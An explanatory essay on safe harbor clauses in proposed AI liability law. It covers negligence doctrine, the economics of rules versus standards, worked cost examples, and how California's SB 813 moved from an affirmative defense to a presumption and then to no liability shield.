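# Safe harbors in AI liability law: protecting developers that follow named safety practices while courts decide the hard cases

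## Rules, standards and safe harbors in liability law

A safe harbor is a clause in a statute or regulation that treats specified conduct as meeting a vaguer legal standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care. People whose conduct fits the clause know in advance that they have complied, while courts judge everyone else under the standard. Safe harbors are common in American law, where they protect online services from some copyright claims over their users' posts, and company managers from liability for financial forecasts made in good faith. Congress seldom uses the name. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, finds the term in only a handful of section titles in the United States Code, the collected federal statutes.

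Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would extend safe harbors to companies that build AI models. A developer that followed named safety practices would gain some protection if its model caused harm and the victim sued. How much this would help the developer, and how much the victim would lose, depends on the law that would otherwise apply.

### A negligence claim

Tort law lets people sue those who have wrongfully harmed them. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. Its most general claim is negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove duty, breach, damage and causation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

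A hypothetical case from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) shows what each of these involves. Researchers testing their company's new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines.

- Duty: the company owes reasonable care to everyone its work foreseeably endangers, and that includes the machines' owners.
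- Breach: the owners must show that the company's containment measures fell short of reasonable care.
- Damage: they need an injury the law recognizes. Broken property counts; courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.
- Causation: the damage would not have happened but for the lapse, and the link between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the company could have anticipated harm of this sort.

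Causation is harder to prove if the company releases the model and a criminal uses it to make the worm. Courts often hold that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation when the defendant could not have foreseen it, and van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept".

A plaintiff who proves all four elements recovers compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss. The plaintiff can also recover punitive damages, but only if the defendant behaved egregiously.

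Under California law, the judge decides whether a duty exists and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024). Jurors get little guidance on breach. Under the state's standard instruction, reproduced in Justia's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

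The best-known attempt to say what that means comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Had he been aboard he would have found the leak, and two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat. Was the barge's owner careless to leave her unattended? Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that no general rule could settle such a question, because the answer depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution when

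B < P × L.

Judge Hand held that the barge owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the wartime harbor was crowded and the January days were short. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss.

Suppose a developer can run an extra round of safety tests for $200,000 before it releases a model. Without the tests, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a flaw will cause $50 million of damage. If the tests would certainly catch the flaw, they prevent an expected loss of 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000, which is more than they cost, so skipping them is negligent. If they would catch it only three times in ten, the expected saving drops to $150,000 and the developer may reasonably skip them. Negligence therefore depends on how much harm the particular precaution would prevent, and the possibility of a very large disaster does not by itself make every precaution obligatory.

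Jurors rarely have numbers like these. They work from expert testimony, earlier decisions, industry customs and any safety rules that applied. Most of that material is thin for AI developers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the first large batch of tort suits over general-purpose models, many about chatbots and suicide. In the best known, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let the case go forward in 2025, but the companies had agreed to settle by January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care required of them.

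Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused no matter how much care it took. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in part to sellers of defective products. Either category might one day cover AI models, but courts are slow to add to the list of dangerous activities, and according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. For now, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. A safe harbor clause that merely deems a developer to have taken reasonable care would not block a strict liability claim, which does not depend on how careful the developer was. A legislature that wants to block strict liability claims too has to name them in the clause.

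### Rules, standards and what lies between

Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while courts work out the content of a standard, such as "take reasonable care", afterwards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65 mph speed limit as an example of a rule, because the driver's speed alone determines the legal result. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, not by how simple or detailed the law is, so a long and detailed law can still be a rule.

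A statute can combine rules and standards. For example, it could ban reckless driving but deem driving below 25 mph not reckless and driving above 90 mph reckless. A court would decide whether driving at any speed in between was reckless.

The ban itself is a standard. The 25 mph clause is a safe harbor, which treats specified conduct as meeting the standard and leaves all other conduct to be judged under it. The 90 mph clause is an unsafe harbor, which treats specified conduct as breaching the standard. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse 2016) calls this a "sure shipwreck". A driver doing 60 in thick fog falls under neither clause, so the court has to decide whether that was reckless. Supporters say this design settles the foreseeable cases cheaply and in advance while leaving judges free to handle the rest.

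Both clauses can produce the wrong result. Under the statute, someone who drives at 20 mph through a crowd of schoolchildren while reading a phone is not reckless, but someone who drives at 95 mph on an empty desert road to get a dying passenger to a hospital is. These are hard cases, meaning disputes that the lawmaker did not foresee or in which applying the statute's words would defeat their purpose. Hard cases can arise inside a safe harbor as well as in the range that neither clause covers, but inside the harbor the court has no discretion to correct the result.

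People can also read too much into a safe harbor. The 25 mph clause does not make 30 mph reckless, or even suspicious. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, stresses that such a clause declares certain facts lawful and is "otherwise silent". Her examples include E-Verify, a federal database that more than a million American employers use each year to check whether a new hire may legally work. As Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) recounts, an employer that ran the check faces no penalty if the worker turns out to be ineligible. An employee can still prove eligibility in another way, such as with a green card. Yet some employers may treat the safe harbor as the limit of the law and turn away anyone the database fails to confirm, including people whose names were misspelled.

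### Degrees of protection

The driving statute uses the strongest word available, "deemed". Legislatures can choose milder words, and drafters and journalists use "safe harbor" for quite different amounts of protection. The table lists these from weakest to strongest, using the example of a developer that followed every practice on a statutory list but whose model still damaged a hospital's computers, leading the hospital to sue for negligence. It also shows which side usually has to prove what, though a statute can change this.

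| Effect of following the list | What the developer must prove | What the hospital must prove | Can the developer still lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Nothing, though it may show the jury that it followed the list | Duty, breach, damage, causation | Yes |
| Bar on punitive damages | That it followed the list | The same four elements | Yes, but it pays compensation only |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | That it followed the list | The four elements, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | Yes, if the hospital overcomes the presumption |
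| Affirmative defense | That it followed the list | The four elements, which are not enough if the defense succeeds | No |
| Immunity | Only that it and the claim are of the protected kind | Nothing it proves about carelessness helps | No |

The top row is roughly the law today. Since *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, a late nineteenth-century Supreme Court decision, most American courts have let a defendant show that it obeyed the safety regulations but have still let the jury find it negligent, usually because regulations are seen as a minimum. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of the common law, a person who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. One accepted excuse is that obeying would have been more dangerous than disobeying.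 Ordinary tort law therefore already turns safety statutes into unsafe harbors, with a few exceptions, but not into safe ones. An AI safe harbor would add the missing protection for developers that follow the named safety practices.

Even the top row does not apply everywhere. In December 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a judgment in a products liability case in which the trial court had excluded evidence that the product met industry and government safety standards. Justice Mundy (2023) wrote that such evidence "remains inadmissible" in these cases.

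A bar on punitive damages probably changes few outcomes, because those damages already require egregious conduct, and a developer that carried out a serious list of precautions would seldom meet that standard. The bar does remove the small chance of a ruinous punitive award, which may matter a good deal to an insurer.

The rebuttable presumption is the hardest to assess, because its strength depends on what evidence the statute requires to overcome it. A presumption is a finding the court must make unless the other side brings enough evidence against it. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, normally by showing that it is more likely than not. If that same showing also defeats the presumption, the developer gains little beyond a favorable jury instruction. The presumption adds meaningful protection when the statute requires stronger proof, such as "clear and convincing"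 evidence, or limits the kinds of evidence that count. Two bills that both create a "rebuttable presumption" can therefore differ more from each other than from the neighboring options in the table.

An affirmative defense is a ground that the defendant must prove and that, if proved, defeats the claim. If the developer proves that it followed the listed practices, the hospital loses, even with excellent evidence that any sensible company would have done more. The hospital can usefully argue only that the developer did not do what the list required. How much room that leaves depends on the wording. "Test for hacking ability before release" is fairly easy to check, while "test adequately" makes the court ask again what a sensible company would have done.

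Immunity also removes the argument about conduct. The usual American example is Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that generally prevents people harmed by a user's post from holding the platform liable. Goldman's lecture slides, *Designing Optimal Safe Harbors & Immunities*, list its prerequisites as "none". A platform need not have been careful, and a judge can often dismiss the suit before the expensive stages begin. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a shield that broad would be ill-advised for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. They are more open to a conditional shield that protects only companies that follow certain regulations or standards, though they want legislatures to be cautious even about that.

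Strictly, only an affirmative defense or a conditional immunity is a safe harbor in the sense of the driving statute. Treating compliance as evidence does not settle liability in advance, and an unconditional immunity does not specify any conduct to follow. A presumption is a borderline case, but bills that use one are usually labeled safe harbors anyway.

### From a speed to a list of practices

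A speed such as 25 mph makes a good safe harbor because drivers can read it off a dial, the police can measure it, and everyone agrees that driving slower is almost always safer. A list of AI safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, installing safeguards against misuse and guarding the model against theft, would lack these advantages. People can dispute whether a developer has followed the practices and how much safer they make anyone, and the list may be out of date within a year.

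Proposals for AI liability law take three approaches to safety practices. The first protects developers that comply. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that opt in, and that certified developers gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The second approach enacts no list of practices and relies on the prospect of paying damages to make developers take precautions. Weil (2024) supports this approach in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, though he prefers strict liability to current negligence law. The third makes the practices compulsory but leaves developers open to suit even when they comply. Ramakrishnan argues for a version of it in which government or neutral experts check developers' precautions while negligence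 law continues to apply.

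## The case for fixing foreseeable cases and leaving the rest to judges

The argument for safe harbors is older than any AI bill, and it begins with the cost of running a legal system. Kaplow compares the cost of working out what reasonable care means for a barge owner or a software company once, before anyone acts, with the cost of working it out again in every dispute. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to study the subject and agree on exact wording. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey one has to predict what a court will decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to apply general words to the case.

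Whether a specific rule is worth writing therefore depends heavily on how often the situation comes up. Millions of drivers take the same kind of bend, so a legislature that studies safe speeds once saves many people from having to work them out themselves. For an accident that happens once in a generation, most of the effort of drafting a rule would be wasted, and a general duty of care works better. Rules have another advantage in Kaplow's analysis, because people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

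### When a type of case deserves its own clause

Since a statute can combine rules and standards, its drafters can ask about each type of case separately. Let n be the number of times that lawmakers expect the type to come up, s the saving each time from having a clear answer, C the cost of writing the clause, and M the total cost of misfit, meaning the harm done where the clause gives the wrong answer. Kaplow's comparison implies that the clause is worth writing when

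n × s > C + M.

Suppose, for illustration, that defining adequate tests for a model's hacking ability takes $5 million of expert and legislative time, and that a clear definition saves $200,000 in legal advice and court time whenever the question arises. The definition breaks even after 25 uses, ignoring any losses from cases it fits badly. Those uses include lawsuits and also companies asking their lawyers how much testing to do before a release.

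Misfit usually grows with use as well. If the definition is too lax, each release that relies on it adds to M. At an average misfit of $250,000 per release, the clause loses $50,000 on each use, so a larger n increases the total loss. The usual advice to write rules for frequent cases therefore holds only if the clause is also right often enough. Drafters can add exceptions to reduce the misfit, though each one raises C and makes the text harder to follow.

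A legislature that applies this test type by type ends up with something like the driving statute, with clauses for the common, easy cases and a general standard for everything else. Stumpff Morrison (2013), in *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion*, calls the result "a sort of synthetic case law in advance". The article compares legal rules to fractals, shapes with infinitely complicated borders, like coastlines. However carefully drafters define the border between careful and careless conduct, they will miss some cases, so no text can always be both precise and reasonable. Stumpff Morrison suggests that drafters settle the most likely situations instead of trying to define the whole border, which would leave judges with fewer hard cases.

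The comparison with case law is helpful, but it also shows what a legislature gives up by acting early. Before a court can set a precedent, someone has to be hurt, sue and refuse to settle. Megan Garcia sued but settled. A legislature can act before any of that, but its drafters have to imagine an accident, while a judge hears evidence from both sides about one that happened. A later judge can also distinguish a precedent, declining to follow it because the new facts differ in some important way. A statute that "deems" certain conduct careful leaves no room for this, which makes it harder to correct.

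### From banks to AI developers

Swire (1993), in *Safe Harbors and a Proposal to Improve the Community Reinvestment Act*, asked more generally when safe harbors are a good idea. The Act requires American banks to invest in their local communities. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller had argued that it imposed enormous compliance costs, exposed banks to protests whenever they applied to merge or open a branch, and might even reduce investment in poorer neighborhoods. Swire proposed a safe harbor that would automatically give banks favorable treatment on those applications if they committed substantial sums to community development banks and similar investments.

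Swire listed four circumstances that make a safe harbor more attractive: many transactions, great uncertainty about how to comply, costly sanctions after the fact and costly clearance in advance. Community reinvestment met all four, but frontier AI meets them only in part.

The case for an AI safe harbor is weakest on the number of transactions. Regulators supervised thousands of banks, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If five developers each made four major releases a year, the question about hacking tests would come up twenty times a year, and the $5 million clause would have to stay useful for fifteen months to break even, which is a long time for a list of AI safety practices. The case is stronger for harms to ordinary users, because a popular chatbot holds an enormous number of conversations and the same kind of injury can recur in many of them, as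 the suits over chatbots and suicide suggest. On this factor alone, a clause about how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user is a better candidate than a clause about a model that helps to cause a catastrophe.

Developers face a lot of uncertainty about what courts will require, because juries have had so little chance to decide what counts as careful AI development. They can also be unsure which practices reduce harm. A safe harbor resolves only the legal uncertainty. If nobody knows whether the listed tests catch dangerous models, the safe harbor clarifies the developer's legal position without reducing the danger.

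Sanctions after an AI accident would be costly too. The parties would need experts to reconstruct how the developer trained and tested the model, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed everything the developer owns. A firm that cannot pay has little to fear from tort law, a problem that *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) raises for banks, whose failures can damage a whole economy. A safe harbor spares everyone the trial, but it does not help a bankrupt developer pay. It helps with disasters of that size only if it persuades developers to adopt practices that prevent them. That incentive is weaker than it looks, because a company gains little from protection against damages it could never have paid.

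A state that examined every model before release would have to hire scarce experts, and developers would have to wait for them. A list of safety practices that developers apply themselves avoids most of this expense and delay. Ball's proposal for certification by private bodies would bring some of both back, but it would also give more confidence that developers do what they say.

Swire also describes how good safe harbors can grow out of experience. Regulators apply a vague standard for a while, learn which conduct is plainly acceptable, and then add specific rules that declare it lawful. This fits Davies's guess about why Congress so rarely uses the words "safe harbor". Davies suggests that Congress passes broad laws, and that judges and agencies create most of the safe harbors later, while working out what those laws mean.

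AI safe harbor bills would reverse the order and write the list first. This is the most serious gap between Swire's theory and its use for frontier AI. A legislature could narrow this gap by letting an agency or an approved private body revise the list, as long as whoever revises it gets reports of accidents, near misses and the outcomes of disputes. Swire's plan needed no new legislation, because the bank regulators could adopt it and presumably amend it by regulation. A list that only a legislature can change is riskier in a field that changes as fast as AI.

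### What lawmakers can learn by waiting

There is also an economic argument for a standard. Kaplow's comparison concerns the cost of gathering information, but some information can't be bought. Companies know what a precaution would cost them and have reasons to exaggerate when a regulator asks. Kotowski and colleagues point out that a regulator has to base a rule on a guess about these costs, whereas under a standard the companies act first and the regulator can learn from what they do.

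In one of their examples, there are many small companies and a precaution worth 0.5 to the public for each company that takes it. The precaution costs some companies 0.1 and others 1. The regulator must impose the same requirement on everyone and doesn't know what share of the companies can comply cheaply, so it treats every share as equally likely. The average cost is then 0.55, which is more than the precaution is worth, so the best rule leaves it out and the public gains nothing.

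Under a standard, low-cost companies take the precaution early because their own costs lead them to think that many others also have low costs and that the regulator will eventually require it. High-cost companies draw the opposite conclusion and wait. The regulator then makes the precaution compulsory if more than 55% of companies have taken it. Companies that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to change course. Even so, the average gain is 0.076, compared with zero under the rule. The gain falls to 0.046 if the regulator knows more about companies' costs at the start, because it then has less to learn by waiting.

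This works because no single company is big enough to influence the result. A company that knows its own conduct will set the requirement has a reason to do less. When Kotowski and colleagues reduced the industry to one company in the same simple model, there was no equilibrium in which low-cost and high-cost companies behaved differently, so the regulator learned nothing from watching. If changing course later was expensive, the company could take few precautions and count on the regulator not to insist on a costly retrofit. A rule avoids this because the regulator moves first. But when changing course was moderately expensive, a standard could still be better, because the company would start with the precaution and drop it later only if its costs were high.

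Frontier AI lies between these two settings, probably closer to the single company. There are few developers, they know far more than lawmakers about how much money and time safety measures take, and each can expect its habits to shape what courts consider reasonable. These conditions favor settling some questions early, although the great uncertainty about costs is a reason to wait. The analogy is imperfect because the regulator in the model orders companies to correct their conduct, while a tort court usually awards damages after the harm.

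Kotowski and colleagues mention a hybrid that would suit such a setting. A rule would first exclude the lowest level of care, and the regulator would use a standard to choose among the remaining levels once it had seen what companies did. This compulsory minimum is closer to an unsafe harbor than to a safe one. A safe harbor, by contrast, gives every developer a reason to adopt the same listed practices, so lawmakers learn less about what developers could have done and at what price. Once the list took effect, regulators would more slowly gain the experience that Swire wanted them to build on.

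### How an uncertain standard distorts care

Waiting for courts to settle the law can do harm because developers may take too little or too much care in the meantime. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985) explains why. In its example, a railroad's sparks set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad gains by running more trains or spending less on devices that catch sparks, but both raise the risk of fire. The right level of risk for society is the point where a little more would cost the farmers exactly as much as the railroad would gain.

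If the railroad knows that courts draw the line at this point, it will stop there. Up to the line it pays nothing for fires, and beyond it the railroad pays for all of them. But suppose that it can only guess where a court will draw the line. Let H be the expected harm at the level of risk it chooses, and F the chance that a court finds this level careless. The railroad's expected bill is F × H. If it reduces the risk slightly, harm falls by a small amount ΔH and the chance of liability falls by a small amount ΔF. Society saves ΔH. The railroad saves roughly

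F × ΔH + H × ΔF.

The part F × ΔH is smaller than society's saving, since the railroad might have escaped liability anyway. Taken alone, this would lead to too little care, for the same reason that a thief who is seldom caught is hard to deter. The part H × ΔF pulls the other way. By being a little more careful, the railroad improves its chance of paying nothing at all, even for fires that its extra care did not prevent. At the right level of risk, it will want to take still more care if

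H × ΔF > (1 − F) × ΔH.

Calfee and Craswell find that a railroad is quite likely to take too much care even when courts' errors are spread evenly around the right level, making them as likely to be too strict as too lenient. This is because a railroad that is slightly too careful wastes a little money, while one that falls slightly short may have to pay for every fire. The main exception is when the right level of risk is close to zero, because the railroad then has little expected harm left to avoid paying for. A railroad that dislikes risk takes even more care.

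The result also depends on how courts calculate damages. Sometimes a court can tell how much harm would have happened even if the defendant had been careful, and it awards damages only for the additional harm. A defendant that is barely careless then pays almost nothing, so the reward for extra caution disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little care.

Vague negligence law does not necessarily make AI developers too cautious. It is more likely to do so when a plaintiff can easily trace the harm to the developer and recover damages for all of it, and less likely when the harm comes from criminal misuse. If a court would probably find that the criminal broke the chain of causation, the developer is unlikely to be held liable, regardless of how careful it was. Because that obstacle to liability does not depend on the developer's conduct, it gives the developer no reason to take more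 care. Calfee and Craswell analyze a similar obstacle, the rule that careless victims recover nothing, and conclude that it pushes injurers toward too little care.

Calfee and Craswell consider two remedies, adjusting damages and shifting the level of care that courts nominally require. Both need information that courts rarely have. The right adjustment to damages depends on the chance of liability at the ideal level of care, and they concede that very little is known about how changing jury instructions affects what juries do. A safe harbor is more direct because it reduces the chance of liability to zero at a named level of care. Lawmakers have to know which level to name, but nobody has to estimate the chance of liability at other levels.

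Companies tend to like this remedy whether or not they have been too cautious. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that when the law becomes less certain, a company may change its conduct only slightly, but the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval costs it money immediately. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), this happens when larger violations are more likely to bring enforcement. They therefore find it unsurprising that large corporations lobby for clear rules and accept less favorable rules in exchange for clarity. An AI developer's enthusiasm for a safe harbor is thus weak evidence that current law makes it waste money on safety. Because developers value a safe harbor, lawmakers can ask for demanding practices in return.

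### A good list and a bad list

An example with invented numbers shows how a safe harbor can do better or worse than an uncertain standard. A developer is about to release a model. If it takes no precautions, the expected harm is 10 (in, say, millions of dollars). It can run safety tests that cost 3 and reduce the harm to 4, and it can add a measure that costs 1 more and reduces the harm to 3.5. The developer pays for the harm only if a court finds it negligent, so its expected cost is the price of the precautions plus its expected damages. The total social cost is the price of the precautions plus all the expected harm, whoever bears it. The example leaves out legal fees.

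| What the developer does | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Chance of being found negligent | Developer's expected cost | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 10 |
| Tests | 3 | 4 | 0.40 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Tests and the further measure | 4 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 4.175 | 7.5 |
| Tests, with a safe harbor for them | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A weak practice, with a safe harbor for it | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

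Without a safe harbor, the developer chooses among the top three rows and buys the further measure, because that option has the lowest cost, 4.175. It has no duty to buy the measure under Judge Hand's formula, since the measure costs 1 and prevents only 0.5 of harm. Yet the measure reduces the developer's expected damages by 1.425, from 1.6 to 0.175. Only 0.2 of that reduction comes from preventing harm, and the other 1.225 comes from looking safer to a court. Calfee and Craswell describe this pull toward too much care.

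A safe harbor for the tests corrects the mistake. The developer's cost with tests alone falls to 3, so it drops the further measure, and the total social cost falls from 7.5 to 7. The developer saves 1.175, but the victims lose 0.675 because they suffer slightly more harm and no longer have any chance of compensation. A legislature that cares about the victims would have to compensate them from another source.

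The developer doesn't need complete protection before it will drop the further measure. It will do so as soon as testing alone costs it less than 4.175, which happens once the chance of being found negligent after testing falls from 0.40 to below about 0.29. A rebuttable presumption might lower the chance that far, and it would leave victims with some chance of recovering damages.

Suppose the legislature chooses badly and the safe harbor names a practice that costs 1 and leaves the harm at 9. The developer adopts it because it would pay 1 instead of 4.175. The total social cost rises to 10, which is as bad as taking no precautions and 2.5 worse than under the uncertain standard. The developer's accounts would not show the mistake, because its own costs would be lower than under any of the other rules. A rebuttable presumption would limit the damage here too, provided that victims could easily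 show that the practice was weak. If they still won eight times in ten, the weak practice would cost the developer 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, and it would go back to running the tests and taking the further measure.

With these numbers, a good list gains 0.5 and a bad list loses 2.5. A legislature that faced only these two possibilities and wanted the lowest total cost should grant full protection only if it was more than five-sixths sure that its list was the good one. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone can be that sure about AI safety practices, or whether developers would take the tests seriously once protection depended on doing them.

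The odds are very different if courts are lenient. Suppose the chance of being found negligent is only 0.35 for a developer that does nothing, 0.20 for one that runs the tests and 0.10 for one that also adds the further measure. The developer's expected costs are then 3.5, 3.8 and 4.35, so it does nothing, and the total social cost is 10. A safe harbor for the tests now leads it to take more care, because running them costs 3, which is less than the 3.5 it expects to pay if it does nothing. The total falls to 7, and the victims are better off even without compensation, because the harm they bear themselves drops from 6.5 to 4. A bad list does less damage here because it leaves the total at 10, although it transfers 2.5 from the victims to the developer.

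A voluntary safe harbor can attract developers only to practices that cost them less than the liability they would otherwise face. If a developer that does nothing faces less than a 0.30 chance of liability, its expected damages are below 3, and it has no reason to pay for the tests. The case for a safe harbor therefore depends on how much care developers take now, how much they fear the courts, and how good the list of practices is.

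## The case for protecting AI developers that follow named practices

The people who brought AI safe harbors before legislatures in 2025 and 2026 argued that courts would set standards for AI too late, that a legislature's own list of practices would soon be out of date, and that developers would accept outside scrutiny if it made them harder to sue. They spent little time on economic models of care.

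The best-known bill was California's SB 813. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent assessment of AI, proposed the bill, and State Senator Jerry McNerney carried it in the legislature. Ball's proposal for private certification of frontier developers, published the same spring, rests on similar reasoning.

### Late courts, slow statutes and a reason to join

Ball objects that relying on tort law alone would leave judges and juries to make AI policy one accident at a time, perhaps differently in each state. Even if one jury finds that a company tested its model carefully enough, victims who took no part in that trial can sue over the same tests, and another jury can disagree. With a certificate, the company would know its legal position before it released the model.

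Protection from lawsuits would also give developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A compulsory one looked hard to pass after Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, which would have required safeguards on powerful models in California. Ball would protect certified developers only when customers misuse their models. Courts already hesitate to blame a company for a criminal's acts, so victims would lose less under this proposal than under general protection. Developers would also gain less, and some might not join.

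Another argument for this approach is speed. McNerney wanted standards from outside experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, warned that technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before anyone had to follow them, in a letter quoted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

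An Ohio bill would let private bodies update their tests of AI systems much faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the state attorney general would license these bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI systems. An IVO could replace an outdated test as soon as the attorney general received its written explanation, and the attorney general would then have six months to reject the change. But an IVO could weaken a test just as quickly, and developers might rely on the weaker version for months before the attorney general stepped in.

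In its statement in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom also compares IVOs to the private board that writes American accounting standards, to the cybersecurity frameworks of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. These are good examples of experts writing standards that a legislature could not have written, but they are weaker evidence for a liability shield. Listed companies have to follow the accounting standards, and investors can still sue over false accounts that an auditor approved. Builders seek LEED ratings even though the ratings give them no immunity.

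### A certificate as a defense: California's SB 813

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, offered the strongest protection. It called the private certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", a name that later drafts changed to IVOs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, sets out how the scheme would have worked:

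1. An organization applied to the attorney general with a plan for auditing developers and dealing with particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.
2. The attorney general decided whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" and whether the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The attorney general could turn a plan down but could not modify it.
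3. An approved organization, whose designation lasted three years, certified models whose developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices. It also had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements.
4. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate was an affirmative defense. The victim could win only by showing intentional misconduct.

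The defense applied to liability in general, so it would have blocked strict liability claims as well as negligence claims. It would also have protected companies that merely used a certified model, although the certifier might know nothing about how they used it. The committee's staff imagined a company that buys a certified system for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the defense would prevent the family from recovering damages from either the company or the developer.

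The staff added that such a company would do better not to look for problems, because problems it did not know about could not be evidence that it had acted intentionally. This objection is more serious than the familiar one that immunity makes people careless. Safety engineers rely on the companies that use a product to report what goes wrong, and the law would have rewarded those companies for not finding out.

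The staff expected developers to take a "check-the-box" approach, since a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. They contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, which would have set a minimum level of care. A certificate that defeats nearly every claim works more like a maximum. They also feared that certifiers, competing for the business of the companies they judged, would lower their standards to attract clients. The checks on this were weak because certifiers would audit their own independence and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. Fathom hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise.

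A coalition of consumer and children's groups also pointed out that the defense depended on whether the certificate was in force on the day of the injury. A developer that had stopped following the rules would therefore keep its protection until the certifier finished withdrawing the certificate, even if the attorney general was already taking action against the certifier.

Supporters had a reasonable answer to part of this. Certification required heightened care, which is more than negligence law requires. If certifiers enforced that standard, certified developers would seldom be negligent, and their victims would rarely lose a good claim. In a letter to the committee, a group of academics and civil society experts made the related argument that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. Fathom later described IVOs as bodies that would keep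 adjusting their oversight as the technology and its risks changed. But these arguments assume that certifiers are strict. They don't help people harmed by a developer that a lax certifier approved, and they give no reason to protect the driverless car company.

Trade associations representing the companies that stood to benefit also had objections. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because it did not define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies, and both groups objected to the industry's small role in the new bodies. Individual developers may have felt differently, but the opposition suggests that even near-total immunity may not attract companies if they can't tell what they must do to earn it.

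### How SB 813 lost its shield

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense, and the Senate Judiciary Committee then approved the bill 10 to 0. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version. Under that version, the court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organization had certified its model. The bill no longer protected companies that used the model, and it did not protect developers against strict liability claims.

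The victim could overcome the presumption by "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". Ordinary evidence of carelessness would have met that test, so the certificate would have added little protection.

The appropriations staff doubted that the change would save the courts money. They warned that it might encourage more claims and make trials more complex, and they put the cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, but they called the overall effect unknown. A presumption in favor of developers seems unlikely to encourage victims to sue. The worry about complexity is more convincing, since the parties could argue about whether the certificate was valid and whether the evidence contradicted the presumption before reaching the question of care. Kaplow expects settling a question in advance to save money, but that saving depends on the answer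 being final.

By January 2026 the presumption was gone too. The Senate's summary of the amended bill describes a state commission that would designate IVOs and lists no protection from liability. TechNet still opposed the bill, now complaining that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Critics of the first version had called the incentive far too generous, but without it the bill gave developers little clear reason to volunteer.

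California's legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, 2026, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, together with AB 1405. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

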